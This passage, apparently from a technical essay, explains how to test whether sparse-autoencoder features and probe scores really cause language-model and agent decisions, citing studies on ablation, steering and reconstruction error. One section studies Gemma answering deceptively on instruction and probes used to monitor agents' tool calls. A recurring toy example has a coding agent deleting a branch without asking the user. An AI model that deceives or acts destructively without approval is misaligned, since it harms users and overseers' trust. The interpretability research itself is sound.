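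The omitted-variable term $c$ arises when the feature is correlated with something the intervention does not change. In the first model above, the probe predicts that raising $x_1$ by 1 will raise the preference by 1, but the true effect is 0, so $c = 1$. Features at different token positions can also be correlated in this way.

The last term, $e$, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but ablation makes a larger edit where the feature is more active. Suppose the feature's activation $x$ is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and $F = x^2/4$. The probe's slope is ½ and the average edit is −1, so $\rho = -½$. The gradient is 0 where the feature is inactive and 1 where it is active, so $\alpha = -1$ and $e = -½$. Setting the feature to zero lowers $F$ from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, or by ½ on average,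 so the probe happens to be right here. The three terms measure the probe's distance from a first-order estimate, which can be wrong when the edit is large.

### How large the error is

Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. The tasks included naming capitals, completing word patterns and doing arithmetic, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. For features chosen by their statistical method, the median first-order effect of steering was 2.8% to 4.6% of what the probe predicted. The mismatch was larger for features with the largest probe weights, whose predicted effects were typically 130 to 400 times those measured by steering the model a small step. The gradient gave the closer prediction in all 380 of these cases.

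The researchers also set single features to zero. When this changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. Much of the probe's shortfall against random guessing (50%) comes from the scoring. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, where many features are never active. It predicted no change for those features, which counted as wrong.

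Cases where both the probe's slope and the first-order effect of steering were reliably different from zero give a better measure of how often a probe gets the direction wrong. The signs were opposite in 27 of 141 such cases for the statistically selected features, and in 22 of 80 for those with the largest probe weights. Using the whole prompt did not solve the problem either. Probes on averages over all positions predicted no change in at most 2% of cases, but typical effects were still only 6% to 30% as large as predicted.

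In the earlier "Turkish" example, the gradient predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the statistical ranking did. The top-ranked feature had a test statistic of 12.2, but removing it had almost no effect. The 23rd-ranked feature had a statistic of 6.5, and removing it made the correct answer more likely, so the feature had been making that answer less likely. In standardized units of log-probability, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, respectively, and the measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201. Similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy showed the same contrast, with smaller effects.

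The choice of method also affects which features an engineer would pick. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest measured response to steering. With a small steering step, the gradient-based ranking was right in all 28 combinations, the statistical method in 4 and the probe weights in 2. Choosing at random would be right in 3.3 on average. When the step was as large as the feature's highest activation, the gradient-based ranking was right in only 16.

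They then removed sets of up to ten features on new prompts. Removing sets chosen by first-order effect changed the output more than removing sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights in every combination they tried. First-order effect also did better than their own statistical method in 23 of 28 combinations, but this advantage was not reliable once they allowed for variation between tasks. A careful observational method can therefore find features that affect the output, even though it can't measure how much each one does.

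### When the model answers deceptively

Engineers usually investigate behaviour quite different from completing facts and sums. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They used a probe from earlier work that separates true from false statements almost perfectly based on the model's activations in this setting. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE, first by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to the feature.

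The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap was similar for shorter and longer lists. Chance would produce fewer than one shared feature, so the rankings are related, but their top features mostly differ. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equal numbers of features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's own output about five times as much as the shared features did. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

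Other comparisons in the same study show that gradients were not always better than probes at finding causes. Removing the top 16 features in the gradient ranking changed only 5.4% of answers, slightly fewer than removing the top 16 in the probe ranking. Neither ranking accounts for how active each feature is, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a method that selects features using both their alignment with the probe and their activation. Removing the 16 features it selected changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as the 18.1% changed by removing the probe's entire direction. The probe was therefore a useful guide to causes when combined with activation.

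In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features pushed the model toward answering "True", and removing them did not make it honest. An engineer who knew only that the features influenced answers under a deceptive instruction, and not in which direction, might have labeled them "deception".

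Which features matter most to a probe can depend heavily on a training setting that barely affects its accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues varied how strongly they penalized large weights in a logistic regression probe. Its accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about 4 of its 30 most important features under the strongest penalty were also among the top 30 without a penalty.

### Tool decisions in recorded agent runs

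Tatsat and Shater took recorded agent runs from an NVIDIA dataset for training models to call tools. At each step, they cut off the text just before the next action and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. They encoded the result with sparse autoencoders at six layers of GPT-OSS 20B and four layers of Gemma 3 27B. They then trained a logistic probe to predict whether the reference action in the dataset was a tool call, using 200 features for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma.

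About half of the held-out steps required a tool, so the accuracies of 75.3% and 71.4% are well above guessing. A second probe classified tool calls as low, medium or high risk. It was right for 90.3% of calls with GPT-OSS and 88.5% with Gemma, only slightly more than the 88.8% and 86.7% that always answering "low" would have scored. But it identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, all of which would have been missed by always answering "low".

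Probes trained on raw activations predicted the need for a tool better than SAE probes did, with accuracies of 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater therefore defend the SAE for its usefulness in auditing. In a table comparing ways of monitoring agents, they rate the "audit utility" of output logs as low, of probes on raw activations as medium and of SAE probes as high.

The "High" rating is a qualitative judgement based on what an auditor could inspect: which features contributed to a warning, which layers they came from, what their labels are and what happens to the probe without them. Tatsat and Shater report no test in which auditors used this information to find a failure's cause. Many of the labels are very general, such as "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", and may describe surface properties of the text.

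Tatsat and Shater's ablation experiment reran only the probe, so it does not show whether the features affect what the agent does. On ten steps per model, removing the top ten GPT-OSS features changed the predicted probability of needing a tool by 0.43 on average, and removing the top 200 Gemma features changed it by 0.15. But the probe computes a weighted sum of features, so setting active features with large weights to zero will generally change its output, whatever role they play in the agent. Tatsat and Shater present the experiment as evidence about the monitor. They could give the same "High" rating even if none of the listed features affected what the agent did.

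Their other results suggest that the agent's action does not always match the signal. When they replayed held-out runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about 75.5% of these failures, and in the main test it had identified 74% of all the steps that required a tool. The features thus seem to indicate a need for a tool about as often when the agent fails to call one as they do in general. On a second benchmark, Gemma called a tool on nearly all of the steps that needed one, but also on 98.5% of those that did not. The probe still matched the reference answers on 77.7% of steps, so whatever it was detecting can have had little influence on whether Gemma called a tool there.

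*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) treats a model's internal judgement that it needs a tool and its action as separate signals, with a probe for each. Steering along the action probe's direction changed the tool decisions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The evidence for the judgement probe is only correlational, because no observable output reliably shows what the model judged internally.

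Gong and colleagues also intervened on the calls themselves. They rescaled the direction they had found with coding prompts and applied it to requests for web searches, database queries and emails. Adding it produced a tool call on every held-out prompt where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it suppressed every call. A random vector of the same size changed none of these decisions. The Barclays study lacks this kind of evidence, although Gong and colleagues tested a different model and a single direction rather than a list of SAE features.

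A vector can also control a decision without matching a simple pattern in the activations. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports vectors that increased or reduced tool use in five open models. Activations at tool-calling steps did not consistently point away from the vector that suppresses calls, though they should have if they encoded tool use in a simple linear way. The paper leaves the reason open. An engineer who looked only for features that cleanly separate tool-calling steps from other steps might miss something that controls the decision.

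### Predictive features as warnings

A warning can be useful without identifying a cause. Someone who monitors an agent for missed tool calls needs an alarm that goes off at the right steps, and the Barclays probe caught about three quarters of them. In the main GPT-OSS test, it also raised a false alarm on 23% of the steps that needed no tool. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the alarm is used. Sending a step to a second check adds little work, but stopping the agent each time might make it unusable.

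*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe's prediction to choose how the model's reply begins. This gave a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than prompting alone or asking the model to reason before acting. Wu and colleagues averaged a model's activations over a few example requests for each tool, then compared the activations for new requests with these averages. The model was more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request was about equally close to the averages for two tools.

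A feature can be useful for predicting an agent's action without causing it, and where only accuracy matters, a probe on raw activations may be a better choice. An engineer can report that a monitor predicted the need for a tool and that the agent did not call one. But to claim that the agent skipped the call because a feature was weak, the engineer would need to change that feature and see whether the agent's choice changed.

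### Steering with features chosen by their activity

Steering experiments provide the best evidence that predictive features are often causal too, although they did not seem to at first. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses a language model to grade steered text on a scale from 0 to 2. Steering with SAE features scored 0.19 and 0.14 at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, while asking for the topic in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both.

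Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute part of this to how people select features. They distinguish features that respond to patterns in the input from features that promote particular words in the output, and find that few features do both strongly. One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

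One study looked for features that affect the output by amplifying each one on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring whether the words associated with its direction became more likely. Keeping only features that scored high on this test raised the AxBench result from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at the other. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best option.

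In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that features chosen for their activity alone can still steer a model well. They matched features to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts, according to how well a feature's activity on a post predicts the tag. They also filtered the features with Arad and colleagues' output test. For several forums, the selected features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting worked better. Removing the output filter made only a modest difference, which Jørgensen and Hansen found surprising. Some of their improvement over the original benchmark may come from tuning the steering strength separately for each feature.

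The task probably explains much of the result. Steering toward baseball succeeds if the model writes about baseball, and a feature that is active on baseball posts is likely to promote baseball words because those posts go on to use them. There is less reason to expect a feature's activity to match its effect in a tool decision. In ordinary text, a tool call does not normally follow a request full of numbers, so a feature that responds to numbers may do nothing to promote the call. Ranking features by activity gives the engineer candidates, but the engineer still has to measure each one's effect on the tool call.

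## Testing the scores by intervening on the model

An attribution score predicts how changing a feature would affect a decision. An engineer can test the prediction by rerunning the saved context with the feature changed and checking whether the agent's preference moves as expected.

Earlier research on game-playing agents showed the need for such tests. Researchers often relied on saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each part of the screen matters to the agent's next move. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence.

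Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent aims at gaps. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Changing that number made the agent play worse, by amounts that depended on the change, but the maps stayed nearly the same. The maps had also suggested that the agent watches for nearby enemies, but moving an enemy closer barely affected its saliency.

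Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish explanations. They tested one kind of agent on two games, and an agent that aims only at gaps on the right would also have failed the Breakout test. Their main demand, that an explanation be specific enough for an experiment to prove it wrong, applies equally to feature scores. For the coding agent that deleted a branch, a specific claim would be that if the features for the cleanup request and the stale branch had been inactive, the agent would have asked the user.

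### Set the baseline

An SAE reproduces an activation imperfectly, so putting its output back into the model can change the decision even if no feature is edited. The engineer should therefore start by encoding and decoding the activation without an edit. Suppose this alone lowers the preference $F$ from 1.5 to 0.9, and $F$ stays at 0.9 when the engineer also removes a feature. Removing the feature had no effect, but without the unedited pass the engineer would have attributed the drop of 0.6 to it rather than to the reconstruction error. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects of single features from this kind of baseline.

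Guo and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues instead subtract the feature's term from the original activation, which leaves the error in place. In the two-number example from the first section, removing the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and coefficient 2 from (2.3, 1.5) gives (1.1, −0.1) with the error and (1, 0) without it. Keeping the error disturbs the model less, but the error may then produce part of the behaviour in a run meant to show what the features do by themselves, so Marks and colleagues report results with and without it.

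### Remove the top features, singly and together

Ablating a feature tests whether the action depended on it. The toy agent's preference for deleting is $F = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 2) - x_3$, with $x_1 = 2$ for the cleanup request, $x_2 = 2$ for the stale branch and $x_3 = 0.5$ for the need for approval. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone to zero leaves $F$ at 1.5, so an engineer who ablated only one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Setting both to zero gives $F = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, and the agent asks the user.

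The two reasons are redundant, since the agent needed at least one of them for the deletion but either was sufficient. A set of scores can therefore pass one test and fail another. Gradient times activation gives each reason a score of 0, which is correct for removing one reason but wrong for removing both. Integrated gradients gives each a score of 1, which is wrong for removing one, but the scores add up to the correct drop of 2 for removing both.

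GPT-2 Small has a well-studied case of redundancy. The model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads help write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit difference between the two names was originally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

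Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. Gong, Lu and colleagues instead remove a known set of components and measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other component. Removing the stale-branch feature changes $F$ by 0 when the cleanup request is present and by 2 when the request is gone, so its effect grows by 2. Removing "deletion needs approval" changes $F$ by 0.5 in both cases, so its effect does not grow. On the GPT-2 task, ranking components by this growth placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. A single decision usually involves few enough active features that an engineer could do the two extra runs per feature.

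A simpler check is to remove every component the explanation identifies and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the components that distinguish living from non-living things, and reports that the second search found almost nothing in four models. The search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

The engineer can also start with every feature at its reference value and restore one at a time. In the toy example, restoring either reason alone raises $F$ from 0 to 2, so this test detects both. But it would miss both if the agent deleted branches only when it had a request and the branch was also stale. Restoring one reason would then do nothing, while removing either would stop the deletion. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this case an AND gate and the kind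 in the toy example an OR gate. They prove that removal can't recover all the inputs of an OR gate and that restoration can't recover all the inputs of an AND gate, and they recommend combining the two methods.

### Keep only the top features

To test whether the listed features are enough for the action, the engineer keeps them and sets all the others to their reference values. Marks and colleagues measure the result with a normalised score. For a set $K$ of kept features,

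$$\text{score}(K) = \frac{F(K) - F(\emptyset)}{F(\text{all}) - F(\emptyset)},$$

where $F(\emptyset)$ is the preference with every feature at its reference value. A score of 0 means that the kept features do no better than none, and a score of 1 means that they reproduce the full preference. Keeping only the cleanup request gives $F = \min(2 + 0,\ 2) - 0 = 2$, and a score of $(2 - 0)/(1.5 - 0) = 1.33$.

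| Features kept | $F$ | Score | Score of the features left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup request | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Cleanup request, stale branch | 2 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Cleanup request, needs approval | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The score for the cleanup request exceeds 1 because the set leaves out the feature that works against deleting. In the third row, the score is a perfect 1 even though the explanation omits one of the two reasons for the deletion. The last column shows the omission, because the stale branch alone would still make the agent delete. Marks and colleagues also compute this complement score, which is ideally 0. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest set with a perfect score needs only one input from each OR gate. An engineer who looks for the shortest explanation with a score near 1 will therefore tend to drop redundant causes.

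Researchers disagree about how to interpret scores above 1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two measures. One treats a higher score as better, which suits someone looking for whatever promotes an action. The other counts any distance from 1 as an error, so a score of 1.33 has an error of 0.33. This suits someone trying to explain the whole decision. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the second measure penalises methods for correctly finding components that oppose the behaviour. A set containing only "deletion needs approval" would score −0.33, even though that feature did affect the decision. For a single action, reporting $F$ itself and marking which features promote the action and which oppose it is probably more informative.

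The score can also show how much a readable explanation leaves out. Marks and colleagues could account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement with fewer than 100 features and error terms. But the set of 86 that they labeled and described in detail for one type of sentence scored only 0.21. The score becomes unreliable when the full preference is close to the preference with no features. If they were 1.5 and 1.4, a change of 0.1 in $F$ would move the score by 1.

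### Rule out other explanations for the change

Removing any features can disturb a model, so the engineer should also remove random sets of the same size. Tiwari and colleagues' comparison of shared, probe-only and random features is a good example. However, a random draw from an SAE's full list is a weak control, because most of the features will be inactive and removing them does nothing. A fairer control draws from the features that were active at the decision and matches the coefficients of the features being tested. Gong, Lu and colleagues went further in their test of three attention heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that came closest to the real set in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing these sets in place of the real one identified the backup heads no better than chance.

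The output also has to remain well formed. If an agent produces a garbled tool call, it has not deleted the branch, but this is little evidence of what the removed feature did. The logit difference can hide the problem because it compares only two tokens, and a third may have become the most likely. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a changed answer only if the model still answered "True" or "False". For an agent, the engineer can let the model write out the whole step and check that the tool call is valid.

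A score's size and sign need separate tests. Suppose a feature has a score of +0.8 for deleting, but removing it raises $F$ by 0.8. The score has the right size but the wrong sign, because the feature was reducing the agent's tendency to delete. Comparing only absolute values would count this as a success. Removing a feature with a positive score should lower $F$, while increasing it should raise $F$, so ablation results need their signs reversed before comparison with steering results.

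For one saved context, the effect of an ablation is a fixed number, so the engineer can report it without a significance test. Tests are needed for more general claims, such as that a method's scores match the effects across many features or contexts. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests of useless scores would produce about five false positives. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran more than 30 tests in one set of comparisons, and two passed before correction, about as many as chance would produce. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

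### Include cases with a known cause

If scores and measured effects don't match, the scores may be wrong, or the test may be too insensitive to show that they are right. Cases with a known cause help distinguish these possibilities. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a small artificial network whose true features are known. It activates one of them, removes the matching SAE feature, and divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the removal affected the intended output about as much as the others.

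Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, a set of connected components that performs the task. The best method ranked the true connections above others 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. Measuring the exact effect of each connection separately gave the right ranking only 28% of the time. Mueller and colleagues may have used too few examples for this slow method, but they also note that the effects of removing components one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together.

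An engineer investigating an agent could add a possible cause to the saved context, such as an instruction to delete old branches, and check whether it changes the agent's decision. If it does, features that respond to the instruction should get high scores. If it doesn't, the case can't be used to judge the scores.

### A full test on movie reviews

Xie and Al-Moubayed combined many of these steps in a study of sentiment in movie reviews. They computed scores from probes and tested them against GPT-2 Small's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". One probe was linear and used all 32,768 features from layer 7, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of them. They compared Shapley values, integrated gradients, gradient times activation and simple probe weights, and measured the true effects by ablating or steering single features.

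For the neural network probe, the first three methods' scores had rank correlations with one another of 0.42 to 0.80, as mentioned earlier. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.) Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were much lower, between 0.20 and 0.28 when the researchers steered all 116 features at the last token. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was reliably different from zero. With the linear probe, the three methods necessarily gave identical scores, which had a correlation of 0.26 with size and −0.05 with direction. The simple probe weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

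After correction, four of the eight tests for the linear probe and two of the seven for the neural network remained significant. The four linear-probe results amount to two findings, because three of them come from identical scores. When the researchers repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features each, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction across all the draws. But the average correlation with size for the linear probe was again 0.26. The draws were too small to detect a relationship that weak, so the data fit a weak link between scores and effects better than no link.

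The known-cause cases were 100 pairs of sentences that differed in one edit. The researchers either deleted the only sentiment word or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference moved in the right direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that the scores rank a feature changed by the edit above a randomly chosen one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

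Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so no single one stands out. Whatever the reason, this matters for agents, which often go wrong because something is missing. If the agent deleted the branch because nobody had told it that deletions need approval, a list of active features could easily fail to show this. The engineer would have a better chance of finding the cause by using a contrasting prompt that includes the rule.

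They also asked whether scores for an individual sentence were more faithful than scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. An engineer explaining a single action would use the scores for the individual sentence. The table gives the average correlation with measured ablation effects over 100 sentences, first for the individual scores and then for the averaged scores.

| Comparison | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
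|---|---|---|
| Size, all candidate features | 0.414 and −0.269 | 0.345 and −0.223 |
| Size, active features only | 0.202 and 0.285 | 0.077 and 0.371 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.144 and −0.311 | 0.094 and −0.438 |

The scores for the sentence had a large advantage in the first row mostly because they reflect which features were active in it, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Among active features, the averaged scores predicted the size of the effect at least as well, and clearly better for the neural network probe. The scores for the sentence still predicted the direction of the effect better, but their correlations were only 0.144 and 0.094, and the gap was wide mainly because the averaged scores tended to predict the wrong direction.

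The study covers one small model from 2019, one layer, one SAE and a simple task, and its scores explain the probes rather than GPT-2's own output. Its measure of GPT-2's preference was also noisy, getting the direction wrong in about a quarter of the cases where the researchers knew the answer, which limited how well any scores could have done. In Guo and colleagues' work, gradients of the model's own output predicted the direction of ablation effects well, as the previous section described. The poor correlations are therefore weak evidence of how faithful an attribution for a large agent's tool call would be. The warnings about agreement between methods and about inactive features depend much less on the model, because both describe ways a comparison can mislead.

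### Edits can create activations the model never meets

These tests can also mislead, because an intervention may put the model in a state that no text would produce, and the model's behaviour there may not reveal how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose all natural activations of some kind lie within a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution.

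This does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. An edit is dangerous when it produces the expected behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recounts a counterexample. A simplified version has two coordinates. The first is 2 when the user asks for a cleanup and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second strongly affects the output but is always 0. Suppose an engineer replaces the activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the value from a prompt without a cleanup request. The activation changes from (2, 0) to (1, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the agent was using the diagonal direction.

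Keeping only a few features is riskier in this respect than removing one, because it changes far more of the activation. An engineer can at least measure the size of the edit. The sets of shared features that Tiwari and colleagues removed made up 5.7% of the activation's length on average. Grant and colleagues trained the intervention to stay close to natural activations, which they offer as a first step. This reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the intervention less accurate. The engineer can also edit the saved text and see whether the decision changes in the same way. This avoids unnatural activations, although one edit may change many features. Atrey and colleagues took a similar approach when they moved the bricks in the game rather than blurring parts of the picture.

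### Later layers can compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. A follow-up, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found the same effect for individual attention heads in several models and described it as imperfect and noisy. This compensation can make a component look less important under ablation than it was in the original run.

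Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation exists before anything is removed. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Other neurons, which they call counterweights, pushed against the verdict in the intact model, in proportion to the main signal. Weakening the signal also weakened this opposition. One counterweight's contribution to the verdict in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal.

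They describe the contribution of such a component as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal from a matching statement with the opposite answer. The slope $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 downstream components they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted results at new values fairly well. However, the researchers had chosen components related to words for truth and falsity, and they read the answer at a single token.

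Gong, Lu and colleagues instead describe backups as dormant until the main heads are gone. Scores from the original run can't reveal a dormant backup, but a counterweight should already have a negative score. On the GPT-2 task with names, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach were counterweights. This supports the counterweight account for most of these heads, though some of the others could be dormant.

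Compensation is a problem only for some questions. Suppose a feature directly adds 2 to the preference for deleting, and a later neuron cancels a quarter of that. Removing the feature then lowers $F$ by 1.5. This is the right answer if the engineer wants to know how much weaker the preference would have been without the feature, but it understates the feature's direct contribution of 2 in the original run.

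### The reference value can change the verdict

Tests depend on the reference value just as scores do. In the toy example, setting both reasons for deletion to zero makes the agent ask, but setting both to an average of 1 leaves $F$ at 1.5, and the agent still deletes the branch. A third option is to use a value from another prompt, which researchers call resampling.

Ahmad and colleagues place all three choices on their $\lambda$ scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on one prompt and 1 on the opposite prompt. Setting it to 2 removes the difference between the prompts and corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, while setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, well past the opposite prompt's value. If the two values were 3 and 2.8, zero would correspond to $\lambda = -29$. Setting a neuron to zero can therefore be a moderate change for one pair of prompts and an extreme one for another. An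 SAE feature that is inactive on the opposite prompt avoids this problem because its value there is already zero.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score for the GPT-2 circuit that handles names was lower with resampling than with averages, and that it rose as more prompts were included in the average. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. According to the paper, researchers who made different choices might have reached a different explanation of the same behaviour.

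*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends averages, although it acknowledges that they can create unnatural activations and remove variation that the model relies on. It argues that contrasting prompts miss anything they share, as with the tool-call template described earlier. In one of its tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so comparing them misses the part of the network that copies the name. Mueller and colleagues got better results with contrasting prompts than with averages, but they also used contrasting prompts in the evaluation, which they say favours scores computed the same way. An engineer should therefore first test the scores with the reference used to compute them, since a mismatch could make correct scores look wrong. Repeating the test with a second reference then shows whether the explanation depends on that choice.

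## What the sparse autoencoder loses or changes

Intervening on features tests their scores but not the SAE's list of features. An engineer can score every feature correctly and still explain the decision badly, because the SAE is a second network that only approximates the model. Its features may leave out something the model used, and an SAE trained differently would have produced different features.

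### Reconstruction error

SAE developers usually report how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction captures. A high share means that the error is small, but a small error can still matter if the output is very sensitive to changes in its direction. In the first section's example, the SAE reconstructed the activation (2.3, 1.5) as (2.2, 1.6), leaving an error of (0.1, −0.1), which is about 5% as long as the activation. If the agent's preference is $F = 8a_1 - 10a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two numbers in the activation, the reconstruction contributes 17.6 − 16 = 1.6. The error, which no feature describes, contributes 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, more than half of the preference.

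The engineer can detect this for a single decision by giving the error its own score. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask how much an SAE loses across a model's predictions in general. They build a proxy for the model by replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and running the rest of the model as usual. From measurements on the proxy, they derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token.

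The derivation has two steps. On any text, the model's loss is at most the proxy's loss plus the absolute difference between the two, so the same holds for the averages. The average difference is the loss gap $\epsilon$. The second step concerns rare features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on calibration text, collect every feature that becomes active there, and restrict the proxy to this pool. The restriction only makes a difference on texts where the SAE would have used a feature outside the pool. If this happens with probability $\eta$, and two losses can never differ by more than $\Delta$, it changes the average loss by at most $\Delta\eta$. Therefore

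$$R(\text{model}) \le R(\text{restricted proxy}) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta,$$

where $R$ is the average loss. To keep $\Delta$ finite, they mix all predicted probabilities half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. They then estimate each term on new text and add a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the amount of text grows.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, whose own loss is 5.29 bits per token. The last column is the bound without the sampling margin.

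| Layer of the SAE | Proxy's loss (bits) | Loss gap (bits) | Same most likely token | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 50% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67% | 7.17 |

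Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a uniform guess. The SAEs at layers 4 to 16 can't meet this standard with any amount of test data, while those at layers 20 to 30 can. The standard is lenient for explaining a tool call, which can depend on a single token. For example, the SAE at layer 24 meets it easily, even though its reconstruction changes the model's most likely next token more than half the time.

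One example is a small deduction from three premises in the prompt: every violinist is a musician, musicians are never completely silent on stage, and Mira is a violinist. Without the SAE, the model's most likely next token is "silent", which completes the conclusion that Mira is not completely silent. With the SAE at layer 12, the most likely next token becomes an exclamation mark. With the SAE at layer 24, it is "silent" again.

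The SAEs on later layers reproduce their own layer better, and the rest of the network amplifies their errors less. The differences between layers were much smaller in GPT-2 Small, so a late layer may not always be the safer choice.

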